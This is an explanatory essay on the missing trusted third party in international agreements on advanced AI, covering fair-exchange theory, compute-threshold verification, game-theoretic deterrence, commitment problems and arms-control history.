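# The missing trusted third party in international agreements on advanced AI

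## What does a trusted third party do, and why do rival states lack one?

A trusted third party is a person, body or system outside a dispute that both sides rely on to observe, keep secrets, judge or enforce honestly. In commerce, courts, auditors, notaries and escrow agents play this role, which allows two people who distrust each other to sign a contract. Rival states have no equivalent that both accept. Rapid progress in artificial intelligence (AI) has made this gap a practical concern. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025) describes states as starting to consider international agreements to manage the technology. An agreement to limit or disclose advanced AI work would have to rest on checks that the rivals carry out on one another, or on a body that each suspects of favouring the other.

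### The four jobs

When a buyer and a seller of a house have never met, whoever goes first, by paying or by handing over the deed, may get nothing in return. An escrow agent removes this risk by collecting the money and the deed, checking each against the contract, and then either passing both on or returning both. *Analysis of a Fair Exchange Protocol* (Shmatikov and Mitchell, 2000) uses the same sale to define fairness: if the buyer cannot obtain the deed, the seller should not be able to collect the money.

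Even and Yacobi proved in 1980 that a buyer and seller of electronic goods cannot guarantee a fair exchange without a third party, even by trading in small steps. *Fair Exchange*, by Pagnia, Vogt and Gärtner, sets out the argument. Suppose that some sequence of messages did guarantee fairness, and let round n be the first in which the buyer holds enough of the seller's item to use it. A distrustful seller would take part in round n only if he already held the buyer's item. But then he could have stopped before round n, when he had her item and she could not yet use his, so the guarantee fails. The proof covers a single swap, whereas states can each continue to show restraint for as long as the other does. Disclosing a secret is much closer to a single swap, because nobody can ensure that the recipient returns it without keeping a copy.

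In the house sale, the escrow agent does four jobs. It observes the facts, checking whether the money has arrived and whether the deed is genuine. It keeps secrets, because it sees papers from each side that the other does not, and reports only whether they are in order. It judges whether the facts meet the contract or breach it. And it enforces the result by releasing or withholding what it holds. In *Formalizing and Securing Relationships on Public Networks*, the computer scientist Nick Szabo lists four closely related properties among the dimensions of contract design: observability, protection from outsiders, verifiability by adjudicators and enforceability.

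Checking secrets without revealing them is the least familiar of these jobs and is easy to get wrong. Pagnia and colleagues describe an agent that lets each party supply its own test of the other's goods. A dishonest party can write a test that sends it a copy of the goods and then reports that they failed. The exchange stops, apparently for good reason, and the dishonest party keeps the copy. An inspector who answers to one of two rival states could similarly pass the other's secrets to that state and then report a failed inspection.

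Several bodies can share the work of a trusted third party. Pagnia and colleagues note that one agent could examine the goods while another carries out the exchange, and that in what they call optimistic designs, the agent acts only if something goes wrong. Ordinary commerce divides the work further among an auditor who observes and keeps confidences, a court that judges, and a bailiff who collects the debt. This division is useful for states because two governments may accept a body for one job and refuse it for another.

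### "Trusted" means able to betray

Security engineers call something "trusted" to describe their exposure to it, not to praise it. Ross Anderson, in *What Is Security Engineering?*, adopts the US National Security Agency's definition: a trusted component is one whose failure can break the security policy, while a trustworthy component is one that won't fail. An agency employee who sells secret keys to a foreign diplomat is trusted but not trustworthy. Szabo (2001), in *Trusted Third Parties Are Security Holes*, takes up a proposal to replace the verb "trusts" with "is vulnerable to". In one confidence trick that exploits this vulnerability, the seller secretly runs the escrow service, takes the buyer's money through it and closes it down.

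If both sides could check a third party completely, they would not need to trust it, because it would have no room to betray them. Software comes closest to this. As an article in Lawfare explains, everyone concerned can inspect a program down to the byte, and its designers can make it remember only what the task requires, which no human inspector can guarantee. Cryptographers set a still higher standard, an imagined third party that is perfectly honest and discreet. *The God Protocols* (Szabo, 1997) pictured it as a deity on everybody's side. In practice, checking tends to shift trust to experts, because few users can examine code or hardware themselves. Trusting the system then means trusting those experts, as Pagnia and colleagues put it.

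Escrow agents mostly behave well because they could lose their licences and reputations, and because a client they cheat can sue. Shmatikov and Mitchell turn part of this into a formal requirement that an honest party be able to prove any misbehaviour by the third party. Such a proof is most useful to someone who can take it to court.

### No authority above states

A government can compel a seller on its territory to hand over a deed, but nobody holds comparable power over governments. International courts and inspectorates work by consent. The International Court of Justice, the United Nations (UN) court for disputes between states, can decide a case only if the states concerned have accepted its jurisdiction, and a state can withdraw a general acceptance. Arms control treaties commonly allow a party to leave after giving notice, and inspectors lose their right of entry when it leaves.

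Enforcement is weakest against the most powerful states. The UN Security Council can order sanctions or authorise force, but any of its five permanent members, including the United States and China, can veto the decision. In 1985, while Nicaragua's case against it was pending at the International Court of Justice, the United States ended its general acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction. The Court ruled against the United States in 1986, and the United States then used its veto to block a Security Council resolution that called for compliance with the judgment.

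Pagnia and colleagues propose a scale of seven grades for exchanges, from full fairness to none. In the three highest grades, the exchange system itself corrects any unfairness. The next three depend on a dispute outside the system, in which a court orders a party to cooperate or pay compensation, or a bailiff acts without its cooperation. Powerful states can refuse a court's authority and face no bailiff, so these middle grades are largely unavailable to them. They must either build a remedy into the agreement itself or go without one.

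Founding a new body does not by itself solve this problem. Szabo argues that established intermediaries such as credit card companies are valuable, but that they evolved around a particular kind of business and that new ones are expensive to build. A third party that everyone must use also decides who may take part, and a state would hesitate to create that power if its rival might capture it. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* cites the difficulty of finding an auditor whom all parties trust as a reason to build checks into computer hardware.

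The two leading AI powers have also objected to outside authority for different reasons. Chatham House, a policy institute in London, judged that the United States had no incentive to constrain its AI industry through international agreements when it could regulate at home if it chose, and that China could not accept third-party access to confidential models and training processes. A body that satisfied one government might therefore still be unacceptable to the other. Chatham House limited these judgments to the present, and thought that durable governance might emerge only in response to a crisis.

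### What states would count and check

An agreement on advanced AI needs something that states can count, and most proposals choose compute, meaning the specialised chips that AI development and use require and the calculation done on them. Engineers measure the calculation in operations, usually written FLOP, each of which is a single step of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. A training run is the long computation that produces an AI model's weights, a very large set of numbers that can be copied and that are, for practical purposes, the model. Inference means running the finished model to get answers or actions from it. Large training runs and much inference take place in data centres, buildings that house the chips and their power, cooling and network connections.

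Compute is a practical basis for an agreement because it is physical. The UN Scientific Advisory Board points out that large-scale AI development needs big installations, which are easier to monitor than data or algorithms, and that few companies can build them. Once a training run has ended, the model's weights have none of these advantages.

Verification is how parties to an agreement establish whether the others are complying, and monitoring is the part that gathers the evidence. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) defines verification more narrowly, as the ability to detect non-compliance. Neither definition implies certainty. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) describe verification as processes or tools that give one party greater confidence that another is following the rules.

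The state that shows its compliance is the prover, and the state or body that checks it is the verifier. In a mutual agreement, each state is both. Some checking is unilateral, done with satellites or intelligence operations and without the prover's help. The rest is cooperative and usually starts from a declaration, the prover's own statement of what it is doing. Harack and colleagues consider unilateral methods of limited use for learning what computations a rival performs, although these methods can reveal, in broad terms, its investment in chips and electricity.

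### Two states and a threshold

Suppose two rival states agree to declare in advance every training run that will use more than 10^26 operations, and to carry out no undeclared run above that threshold. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) analyses an agreement of this form between the United States and China but leaves the threshold open.

If a recent AI chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, which is a reasonable assumption, one chip would need about 2.9 million days to perform 10^26 operations. A cluster of 30,000 such chips would cross the threshold in a little over three months. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) calls this kind of run large-scale compute use, meaning thousands of AI chips working for multiple months.

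The agreement needs all four jobs done, and observing is the largest. Baker and colleagues divide it into two tasks. The verifier must confirm that declared runs are what the prover claims, and establish that there are no undeclared runs in known or hidden data centres. The second task adds difficulty because a declaration can be accurate but incomplete, as when a state describes three runs correctly and omits a fourth.

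For the declared runs, Daley imagines that national law would require laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large clusters to keep records that reveal tampering. A technical secretariat, governed jointly by the two states, would compare these records with inventories of chips and request access to a site when the evidence suggested a breach. For the undeclared runs, each state would rely heavily on its own intelligence agencies. The advantage is that each state already trusts its own agencies, but Baker and colleagues note that outsiders find this kind of evidence harder to verify. For example, a satellite image that convinces the government that took it may not convince others.

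Secrecy matters because one cluster of chips may serve a commercial laboratory, an intelligence agency and a military programme in the same month. The verifier needs to learn whether a training run exceeded 10^26 operations, but not what the model is for, how the laboratory trains it or how quickly the state could assemble more chips. The verifier might be the secretariat's staff, or equipment and software that both states have examined.

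Judging whether a state has breached the agreement can be hard. A state might begin a training run planned at 9 × 10^25 operations, declare nothing, and finish at 1.1 × 10^26. It might train two models with 6 × 10^25 operations each and then combine them. Whether either counts as a breach depends on definitions, and Daley would have the parties settle in advance what a significant breach is and what consequences follow. Baker and colleagues suggest that the agreement could treat a refusal to cooperate with verification as a violation in itself, so that nobody has to prove what the refusal concealed. Some cases would still be doubtful. A joint commission could hear them, though its two halves might deadlock, or an outside panel could, if the states found one that both accepted. Otherwise, each state would judge for itself.

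It is hardest to imagine a third party doing the job of enforcement, because no outside body could switch off a major power's data centre against that power's will. The states would have to enforce the agreement themselves. Daley's examples of how they could do so are closer inspection and the suspension of reciprocal market access. An injured state could also leave the agreement.

### Agreements to warn and agreements to limit

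These two rules let either state train a model of any size as long as it declares the run first, so this is an agreement to warn. An agreement to limit would add a ceiling, such as a ban on all runs above 10^27 operations, declared or not. Daley calls warning "a weaker bargain than a capability cap", but he considers it useful because it reduces the harm from surprise while development continues.

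Both kinds of agreement require a search for undeclared runs, but compliance with a limit also depends on the exact size of each declared run. A state might declare a run of 9 × 10^26 operations and secretly continue to twice that figure. Under the warning agreement, its rival would at least know that a very large run was in progress, but under the limit, the state would have broken the central rule. The verifier of a limit therefore has to examine the work itself more closely, which puts more secrets at risk.

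The rewards of cheating also differ. A state that evades a duty to warn gains surprise, while one that evades a limit gains a lead over a rival that has been holding back. The rival cannot recover the lost time by leaving the agreement, so judgment and enforcement matter more under a limit. After a failure to warn, the injured state can speed up its own programme without needing a third party's permission.

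Warning is more demanding because it also requires speed. If the verifier discovers an undeclared run only after the state has trained the model and copied the weights, in Daley's terms it has information but not a warning. In the three-month run described above, evidence would have to arrive within weeks to leave time for a response.

Even this modest bargain depends on what the two states believe about the race between them. Daley expects it to appeal when both foresee continued development, when neither thinks a small, temporary lead will become a lasting monopoly, and when the drawbacks of emergency efforts to catch up would outweigh the benefits of concealment. If a large enough lead would be lasting and decisive, the state behind may still want warning, but the leader would have no incentive to take part.

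## Why do agreements fail when nobody can check them?

Two states can both prefer an agreement to an open race and still break the agreement, because each gains by cheating no matter what the other does. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Under the agreement to declare large training runs, each state can comply, or cheat by training a large model in secret. The table gives an illustrative value to each outcome, with State A's value first.

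| | State B complies | State B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **State A complies** | 6, 6 | −4, 10 |
| **State A cheats** | 10, −4 | 0, 0 |

If State B complies, State A gets 10 by cheating and only 6 by complying. If State B cheats, State A gets 0 by cheating too and −4 by complying. State A does better by cheating in both cases, and the same is true for State B. So both cheat and get 0, although each would get 6 if both complied. Promising to comply doesn't change these payoffs. Harack and colleagues draw the same comparison and add that better checking can make such deals possible. They cite new methods of verifying missiles late in the Cold War, which eventually allowed the United States and the Soviet Union to conclude the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987.

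*Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* (Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes the problem as an assurance dilemma, in which neither rival knows whether the other will keep its word, even when an agreement would benefit both. It cites an interview in which US Vice President JD Vance was unsure whether the United States would pause AI development if the risks became intolerable, because China might not pause too.

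This worry can arise even between states that are not tempted to cheat. Suppose secret training is so dangerous to the state doing it that cheating while the other complies is worth 5 instead of 10. Each state would then comply if it expected the other to comply, but cheat if it expected the other to cheat. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) doubts that two states would have much trouble with a pure coordination problem of this kind, since they could talk. Talking helps less if neither state knows whether the other values cheating at 5 or at 10, because a state tempted to cheat would offer the same reassurances as one that was not.

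### How likely must detection be?

Inspection can remove the temptation to cheat without catching every violation. Let g be what a state gains by cheating undetected, compared with complying. Let L be what it loses if caught, and p the probability of detection. Assume that the rival complies, and that a state caught cheating forfeits the gain as well as suffering the loss. On average, cheating is then worth (1 − p)g − pL. The state complies when this is below zero, which means when

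p > g/(g + L).

In the table, undetected cheating raises a state's value from 6 to 10, so g is 4. If the rival catches the cheating and abandons the agreement, both states race and the cheater falls from 6 to 0, so L is 6. The threshold is 4/10, or 0.4, so a system that missed half of all violations would still be good enough.

Now suppose a state believes one secret training run could give it a decisive lead, one its rival could never close. Undetected cheating might then be worth 100 instead of 10. That makes g 94 while L is still 6, so the threshold rises to 94/100, or 0.94. Inspectors would have to miss fewer than 6 violations in 100. The chips, data centres and inspectors are the same in both cases, and the threshold rises only because the state believes it has more to gain from cheating.

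A heavier penalty could in principle make up for weaker inspection. But to bring the threshold back down to 0.4 when g is 94, L would have to be 141, more than 23 times the loss from the agreement's collapse, and there is no authority above the two states to impose the difference. Combining several detection methods is more promising. Three independent methods that each caught 61% of violations would together catch about 94%. However, methods often fail together, because a state that hides a data centre from satellites will probably also disguise its electricity supply and choose its staff carefully.

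Inspection has to be strong enough to deter whichever state expects to gain more from cheating. Suppose State A values cheating at 10, State B values it at 100, and inspection that catches 60% of violations deters only State A. If State A knew how much State B valued cheating, it would have no reason to sign. Even two states that expected to gain little from cheating could fail to agree if each overestimated how much the other expected to gain.

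This simple model leaves out false alarms, which make compliance less attractive because an innocent state may suffer the penalty. It also treats p as known, whereas a state deciding whether to cheat relies on its own estimate. An intelligence source that this state doesn't know about therefore cannot deter it from cheating, although the source may expose the cheating afterward.

The assumption about timing matters even more. If the verifier discovers the run only after the state has trained the model and copied its weights, the state is penalized but keeps the gain. Cheating is then worth g − pL, and the state complies only when p exceeds g/L. With a gain of 4, this raises the threshold from 0.4 to about 0.67. With a gain of 94, g/L is more than 15, so even certain detection would not deter the state. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse reach a similar conclusion from the scale of the possible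 harm. A catastrophe could make later penalties pointless, so they want a system that prevents violations as well as deterring them.

### Knowing about the present and trusting the future

Better detection solves the information problem of whether a state has cheated, but not the commitment problem of whether a state that complies today will still do so when the balance of power has shifted. Fearon uses this distinction to explain why rational governments fight wars. Because war is costly, there should always be some settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting, but he argues that either problem can prevent them from reaching it.

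One reason agreements fail is that states have private information about their strength and resolve, and reasons to misrepresent it. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, Russian leaders refused to make real concessions because they believed Japan was too weak to dare attack. Japan's government knew more about its own army and had better intelligence about Russia's forces in the region. It could not persuade the Russians by telling them it was stronger than they thought, because they would have had no reason to believe it, and explaining how it planned to win would have made winning harder.

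Commitment problems can cause a war even when neither side has secrets. Fearon's model of preventive war shows how. Suppose, for example, that two states divide a benefit worth 1 each year, and each values next year's benefit at 90% of this year's, so permanent control of all of it is worth 10. State B has a 50% chance of winning a war now, but only a 30% chance from next year, because State A is growing stronger. The winner takes everything for good, and fighting reduces each side's payoff by 2.

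Fighting now is worth 0.5 × 10 − 2 = 3 to State B. A permanent even split would be worth 5 to each state, so both prefer it to war. But from next year, fighting will be worth only 0.3 × 10 − 2 = 1 to State B. State A will then be able to demand 90% of the benefit every year, and State B will accept, since the remaining 10% is also worth 1. Even if State A gives State B the whole benefit this year, peace is worth only 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9 to State B. State B therefore attacks now, although both states understand each other perfectly and would be better off with a permanent even split.

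An AI agreement could fail in the same way even if every declaration were true and complete. Inspectors might confirm that State A's declared training runs will soon give it overwhelming military power, which would give State B better information but also a stronger reason to act early. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies both of Fearon's mechanisms to a race for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and treats the commitment problem as the more serious danger.

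Fearon argues that in 1914 Germany's fear of growing Russian power probably made its leaders more willing to risk war, in combination with other causes such as private information. He does not claim that fear of decline usually causes wars by itself. One possible remedy he identifies is for the rising state to transfer some of its new strength. European powers once did something like this when a state that gained territory allowed its rivals compensating gains. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse suggest a somewhat similar deal, in which states that refrain from building the most advanced models receive access to them. But the supplier could withdraw that access once it was strong enough, so the recipient would still depend on a promise.

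### Outside guarantees in civil wars

Civil wars offer evidence about what a third party can add when two sides cannot make their promises believable. Between 1940 and 1990, 55% of wars between states ended in negotiated settlements, compared with 20% of civil wars, according to Barbara Walter's *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement* (1997). Walter attributes the gap to disarmament. States that make peace can keep their armies and withdraw behind their borders, but the two sides in a civil war must merge or disband their forces, so they lose the means of enforcing the settlement as they carry it out.

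Walter examined 41 civil wars, each with at least 1,000 battle deaths a year. Serious negotiations took place in 17 of them, and 8 of those ended in a settlement that lasted at least five years. She also looked for guarantees, meaning promises by an outside power to protect the two sides while they carried out the treaty. These ranged from a public promise to intervene to a deployment of more than 10,000 soldiers. All 6 wars with a guarantee ended in a lasting settlement, compared with 2 of the 35 without one. Among the wars with serious negotiations, 2 of the 11 without a guarantee ended in a lasting settlement.

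The two exceptions, Colombia in 1958 and Yemen in 1970, are consistent with Walter's explanation. The warring parties there had no organised armies to disband, so they did not have to go through a period when they were defenceless. Mediation had no statistically significant effect. A mediator may help enemies agree on terms, but these enemies often agreed and then failed to carry out the terms. In *Committing to Peace*, Walter extended the data to 1992 and again found that civil wars rarely end in settlements without active outside intervention.

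Outside powers might simply have offered guarantees where peace was already likely. Walter tested this by repeating the analysis on the 17 wars with negotiations and by examining how individual settlements came about. In Uganda in 1985, the two sides agreed to share government posts and create a joint army. Britain and Canada declined to join the planned peacekeeping force, and the parties never carried out the agreement. The case supports her explanation but does not rule out the alternative, since Britain and Canada may have declined because they expected the agreement to fail.

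Six cases are also a small sample for a general rule, and at least one is debatable. Walter counts Lebanon's 1976 settlement as a success, but many histories treat the fighting there as a single war that lasted until 1990.

How much her finding applies to AI depends on what an agreement requires states to give up. An agreement to give warnings leaves each state able to respond to cheating, like states that make peace but keep their armies. A strict limit on AI may be closer to disarmament in a civil war. The guarantors in Walter's cases also had enough force to restrain either side, whereas no outside power could restrain the United States or China. More encouragingly, she found that guarantors did not have to be neutral. White Rhodesians seem to have felt safer because they saw Britain as favouring them.

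### Can repetition and reputation replace an enforcer?

States deal with one another year after year, so the prospect of future dealings can deter cheating without an outside enforcer. Suppose the two states face the choices in the table every year, and each learns at the end of the year what the other did. If one cheats, the other never complies again. The cheater gains 4 once and loses 6 in every later year. If a state values each year at a fraction d of the year before, the later losses are worth 6d/(1 − d), and it complies when d is above 0.4. In general, d must exceed g/(g + L), the same fraction that set the threshold for detection. For a state that believes in a decisive lead, d must be above 0.94.

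Even this figure is too optimistic if the lead is decisive. Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers who both prefer peace to an open gunfight, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. However long they expect to live near each other, the threat of retaliation deters neither of them, because the victim would be dead. Similarly, a state that expects to put its rival permanently out of the competition has little to fear from the rival's later response.

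Robert Keohane's 1984 book *After Hegemony* makes the best-known case that states can cooperate without a central enforcer. He argued that international regimes (shared rules and the institutions that support them) help governments pursue interests they already share. Regimes make negotiation easier and provide information about who is complying. They also link dealings across issues and over time, so a government that breaks one agreement risks its reputation in others. Keohane was writing mainly about economic relations among wealthy market economies, where the common interests were large and no single violation threatened a country's survival. His argument applies more easily to a modest AI agreement between states that trade extensively than to a strict limit between military rivals.

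Reputation works only if somebody keeps track of what each party has done. Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990), in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, show how a third party with almost no power of its own could do this. Their model draws on the Champagne fairs of twelfth- and thirteenth-century France, where merchants met many strangers and could cheat one and leave. In the model, a merchant asks a private judge about a potential partner's record before trading. If the partner then cheats, the merchant can bring a complaint and the judge can award damages. The judge cannot seize the goods of a merchant who has gone home, but he can record that the merchant did not pay, and others will then cheat that merchant or refuse to trade with him.

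The rules give merchants an interest in keeping the system working. A merchant can bring a complaint only if he first asked the judge about his partner, so he has a reason to ask, and the judge can charge for answering. Milgrom and colleagues find that this can sustain honest trade if inquiries and hearings are cheap enough compared with the profits from trading. They also consider a corrupt judge who threatens to damage an honest merchant's reputation unless he pays a bribe, and show that the system can survive some such threats.

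The history behind the model is in doubt. *What lessons for economic development can we draw from the Champagne fairs?* (Edwards and Ogilvie, 2011) finds that public authorities enforced contracts at the fairs. The counts of Champagne ran several levels of courts, and by the 1260s their fair-wardens could confiscate goods, impose fines and imprison people. The wardens also used exclusion, but they did so as officers of a ruler. They once threatened to ban all citizens of Artois after an official there imprisoned a merchant on his way to the fairs. The model still shows that record-keeping without coercion can work under certain conditions, but the fairs are poor evidence that it worked in practice.

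A similar body for AI could keep the states' declarations, record disputes and tell other governments which state had refused to answer questions. Its influence would depend on how those governments responded. Milgrom and colleagues note that a reputation system may need enough traders and trades to work. There are only two leading AI powers, so if one cheats, the other cannot replace it with a more honest partner, and smaller states may depend too heavily on the cheater's technology to shun it.

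### High compliance can mean low ambition

Governments obey most of their treaties most of the time, so enforcement might matter less than the prisoner's dilemma implies. The legal scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued in the 1990s that violations usually result from unclear rules or a lack of capacity to comply, and that states can deal with most of them through discussion and help.

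In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued that a high rate of compliance may show only that the treaties are shallow. They measured a treaty's depth by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. States gain little by cheating on a shallow treaty, so it needs little enforcement. A deeper treaty gives them more reason to cheat, so it needs a stronger threat of punishment.

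Suppose neither of the two states plans a training run larger than 10^27 operations, and they agree to a ceiling of 10^29. Both would comply, but the agreement would not have changed what either state did. In the terms used earlier, g would be close to zero, so almost any chance of detection would be enough to deter cheating. If they then lowered the ceiling to 10^26, their compliance with the old ceiling would be weak evidence that they would obey the new one.

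Depth is hard to measure because nobody can observe what states would have done without a treaty. A shallow agreement may also be useful preparation, since it lets states test inspection methods while the stakes are low. Still, the objection means that agreements on activities that states were happy to give up cannot show how much checking a serious limit on AI would need.

### Checking cannot supply the wish for restraint

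Every calculation so far has assumed that both states prefer the agreement to an open race. The loss L is what a state gives up when the agreement collapses, so it is positive only if the state has this preference. If the leading state expects to win an open race and values that outcome at 6 or more, its L is zero or negative, and no probability of detection can exceed the threshold.

Walter also qualifies her own finding this way, since an outside guarantee can help enemies who already want to stop fighting but cannot end a war that one of them prefers to continue. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse likewise expect the assurance dilemma to become the main obstacle only if the American and Chinese governments start to take the risks of AI more seriously. Until then, a government that would refuse to limit its AI anyway may say it is refusing because its rival cannot be trusted. Reliable checking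 would remove that excuse, but a government that expected to win the race would still refuse.

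## Why can rivals not simply inspect each other?

Even if two rival states both want an agreement, letting each other's inspectors look wherever they like is risky. An inspector who can confirm compliance will usually learn other things too, some of which would help a rival in a race or a war. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this transparency-security tradeoff is the main reason states so seldom agree to limit their weapons. Money is a much smaller obstacle, since inspectors cost very little compared with weapons or AI data centres.

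### Enough access to reassure, but not enough to harm

Coe and Vaynman model a prover that may arm in secret and a verifier that wants to stop it from arming. In each round, the verifier can attack the prover, impose sanctions on it or build up its own arms, or it can offer to settle their disputes. The prover decides whether to allow inspection and whether to accept the offer, and then whether to pay for an arms programme, which may or may not succeed in that round. The verifier then receives a signal that may reveal the programme. Inspection makes the signal more reliable, but it also improves the verifier's prospects in a war or an arms race.

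Without an agreement, the prover refuses inspection and arms, and the verifier either tolerates this or responds at great cost. Both could gain by avoiding these costs, so the verifier offers better terms in return for restraint. If the verifier's own intelligence gathering is good enough to deter cheating, the deal needs no inspection. Otherwise, the prover must allow enough access that it would expect to be caught if it armed, but not so much that the verifier would do better by using what it had learned than by keeping the agreement. If deterring cheating takes more access than the prover can safely give, no agreement is possible.

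For example, suppose, as before, that the agreement is worth 6 to each state and an open race is worth 0. Suppose also that the verifier's own intelligence would catch 30% of undeclared training runs, and that full access to the prover's sites would raise this to 100%. What the verifier learned from full access would also raise the value of breaking the agreement from 0 to 10.

| Share of sites open to the verifier | Chance of catching an undeclared run | Value to the verifier of breaking the agreement |
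|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 0 |
| 20% | 44% | 2 |
| 50% | 65% | 5 |
| 95% | 96.5% | 9.5 |

The verifier keeps the agreement only while breaking it is worth less than 6, so the prover can safely open up to 60% of its sites. If the prover has little to gain by cheating, a 40% chance of detection deters it, which requires opening only 14% of its sites. Any level of access between 14% and 60% would therefore work. If the prover believes that one secret run could give it a decisive lead, deterring it requires a 94% chance of detection and access to 91% of its sites. With that much access, the verifier would rather break the agreement, so no level of access works.

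Coe and Vaynman find that if inspection revealed nothing except compliance, the two states could always make a deal, however great the temptation to cheat. The inspected state could keep granting more access until the inspecting state would see any cheating at once. This result assumes that the inspecting state learns of an arms programme while it can still react. It also treats arming purely as an expense, whereas a large training run may earn money, and Coe and Vaynman acknowledge that their model leaves out limits that sacrifice civilian benefits. An agreement to declare training runs requires no such sacrifice, so it fits the model better than a ceiling on those runs would.

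### Iraq, battleships and missiles

Iraq between the 1991 Gulf War and the 2003 invasion is the starkest historical case. Iraq had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes by 1996, yet it kept obstructing UN inspectors. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on work by Gregory Koblentz, argue that the government was protecting Saddam Hussein's life. His palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them, and the security office that concealed the weapons programmes also guarded him. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA reportedly used inspection visits to coordinate with people plotting against him. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence that Iraq had weapons to hide.

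Baker and colleagues suggested that refusing to cooperate with verification should itself count as a violation. Iraq's case illustrates a risk of this rule, which could punish a state for guarding a secret that has nothing to do with the agreement. Coe and Vaynman conclude that there would have been no war in 2003 without the tradeoff between transparency and security, but that is harder to accept. Removing Saddam Hussein had been official American policy since 1998, and a government with that aim might have wanted war even after proof of disarmament.

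Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, where spies and newspapers could follow its progress, so the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 needed no inspectors. Limits on military aircraft would have needed inspectors, because a factory for civilian aircraft could soon produce bombers. Britain objected to inspection because it wanted to hide its weakness. The Admiralty considered some stocks of war material dangerously low, and thought this tolerable only while other countries did not know. Ministers feared that if France learned of this weakness, it would stop believing Britain's promise to defend it. A state whose AI chips were scarce or unreliable might refuse inspectors for a similar reason.

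In 1964, the United States proposed a freeze on missile numbers, verified by inspections. The Soviet Union refused the inspections, and American officials privately doubted that they could accept them either. By the SALT I agreement of 1972, satellites could count missile launchers, and the United States had dropped its demand for inspections. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 needed inspectors because the missiles it covered were mobile. American negotiators first asked for access to any site at any time, then reconsidered when they realised what Soviet inspectors would see under the same rule. They settled for narrower access, including a sensor at the gate of one Soviet missile factory. According to the appendix to Coe and Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the sensor distinguished banned missiles from permitted ones by the dimensions of the second stage, without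 exposing the rest of the design.

These cases are good evidence that governments worry about what inspectors will learn, because much of the evidence comes from internal documents, but they are weaker evidence that this worry decided each outcome. How severe the tradeoff seemed was partly a matter of opinion, which could change quickly. In the mid-1980s, Soviet political leaders concluded that their generals opposed inspection mainly to conceal waste and incompetence, and a danger that had held up agreements for decades then came to seem small.

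### Silos and fermenters

The tradeoff is worse for some technologies than for others. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, attribute this to distinguishability and integration. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use, which determines how closely inspectors must look. Integration is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology, which determines how much else inspectors will see. The table gives examples from their study of 24 military technologies.

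| | Few uses | Many uses across the military and economy |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since 1970: the best prospects for agreement | Warships: agreements that rely on intelligence or restricted access |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspections | Biotechnology and cyber weapons: a "dead zone" with almost no agreements |

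Long-range missiles became easier to control over time. In the early 1960s, the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for its missiles and its space rockets. Later it put the missiles in underground silos, which looked nothing like a space centre. A fermenter is much harder to judge from outside. Daley points out that it may produce beer, vaccines or biological agents, and that the plant around it may contain valuable commercial secrets. The Biological Weapons Convention still has no standing verification system, although Daley notes that disputes over biodefence and export controls also contributed.

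Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone, because inspectors would have to examine the inner workings of a system to learn its purpose, and this could expose secrets about many other systems. They suggest that states might do better to restrict the use of such technologies than their possession, though a state could then respond to a violation only after the damage was done.

Their forecast concerns controls on military AI, however. This agreement requires parties to declare every training run above 10^26 operations, whatever its purpose, so the verifier does not have to establish what a run is for. Inspection could still expose other work on the same cluster. If a verifier can tell a large training run from other heavy computing, the agreement is more like limits on warships than a ban on biological weapons.

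### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. According to Time's *World Test Ban Chronology*, they had suggested 20 visits a year in 1960 and had come down to seven by February 1963. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would consider only two or three. He had often said that more than three would amount to spying, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*.

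A misunderstanding made the dispute worse. In late 1962, the American negotiator Arthur Dean spoke informally with a Soviet deputy foreign minister, without an interpreter. The Soviet side believed he had offered two to four inspections, while Dean maintained that he had said eight to ten. In April 1963 the United States and Britain proposed spreading a fixed total over seven years. *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, a press report in the archive Papers Past, gave the likely total as 30, or just over four a year. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the Moscow talks records that in July Khrushchev withdrew his offer of inspections. The treaty that followed in August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground.

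As Daley observes, neither three nor seven was a scientific finding. Suppose, for illustration, that a country has 70 ambiguous tremors in a year and that 10 of them are secret tests. If inspectors choose sites at random and always recognise a test site, seven visits have a 68% chance of catching at least one test, and three visits have a 37% chance. If only one tremor is a test, the chances fall to 10% and 4%. Seismologists can help estimate such figures, but they cannot say whether a single secret test would matter or how large a risk of missing it a government should accept.

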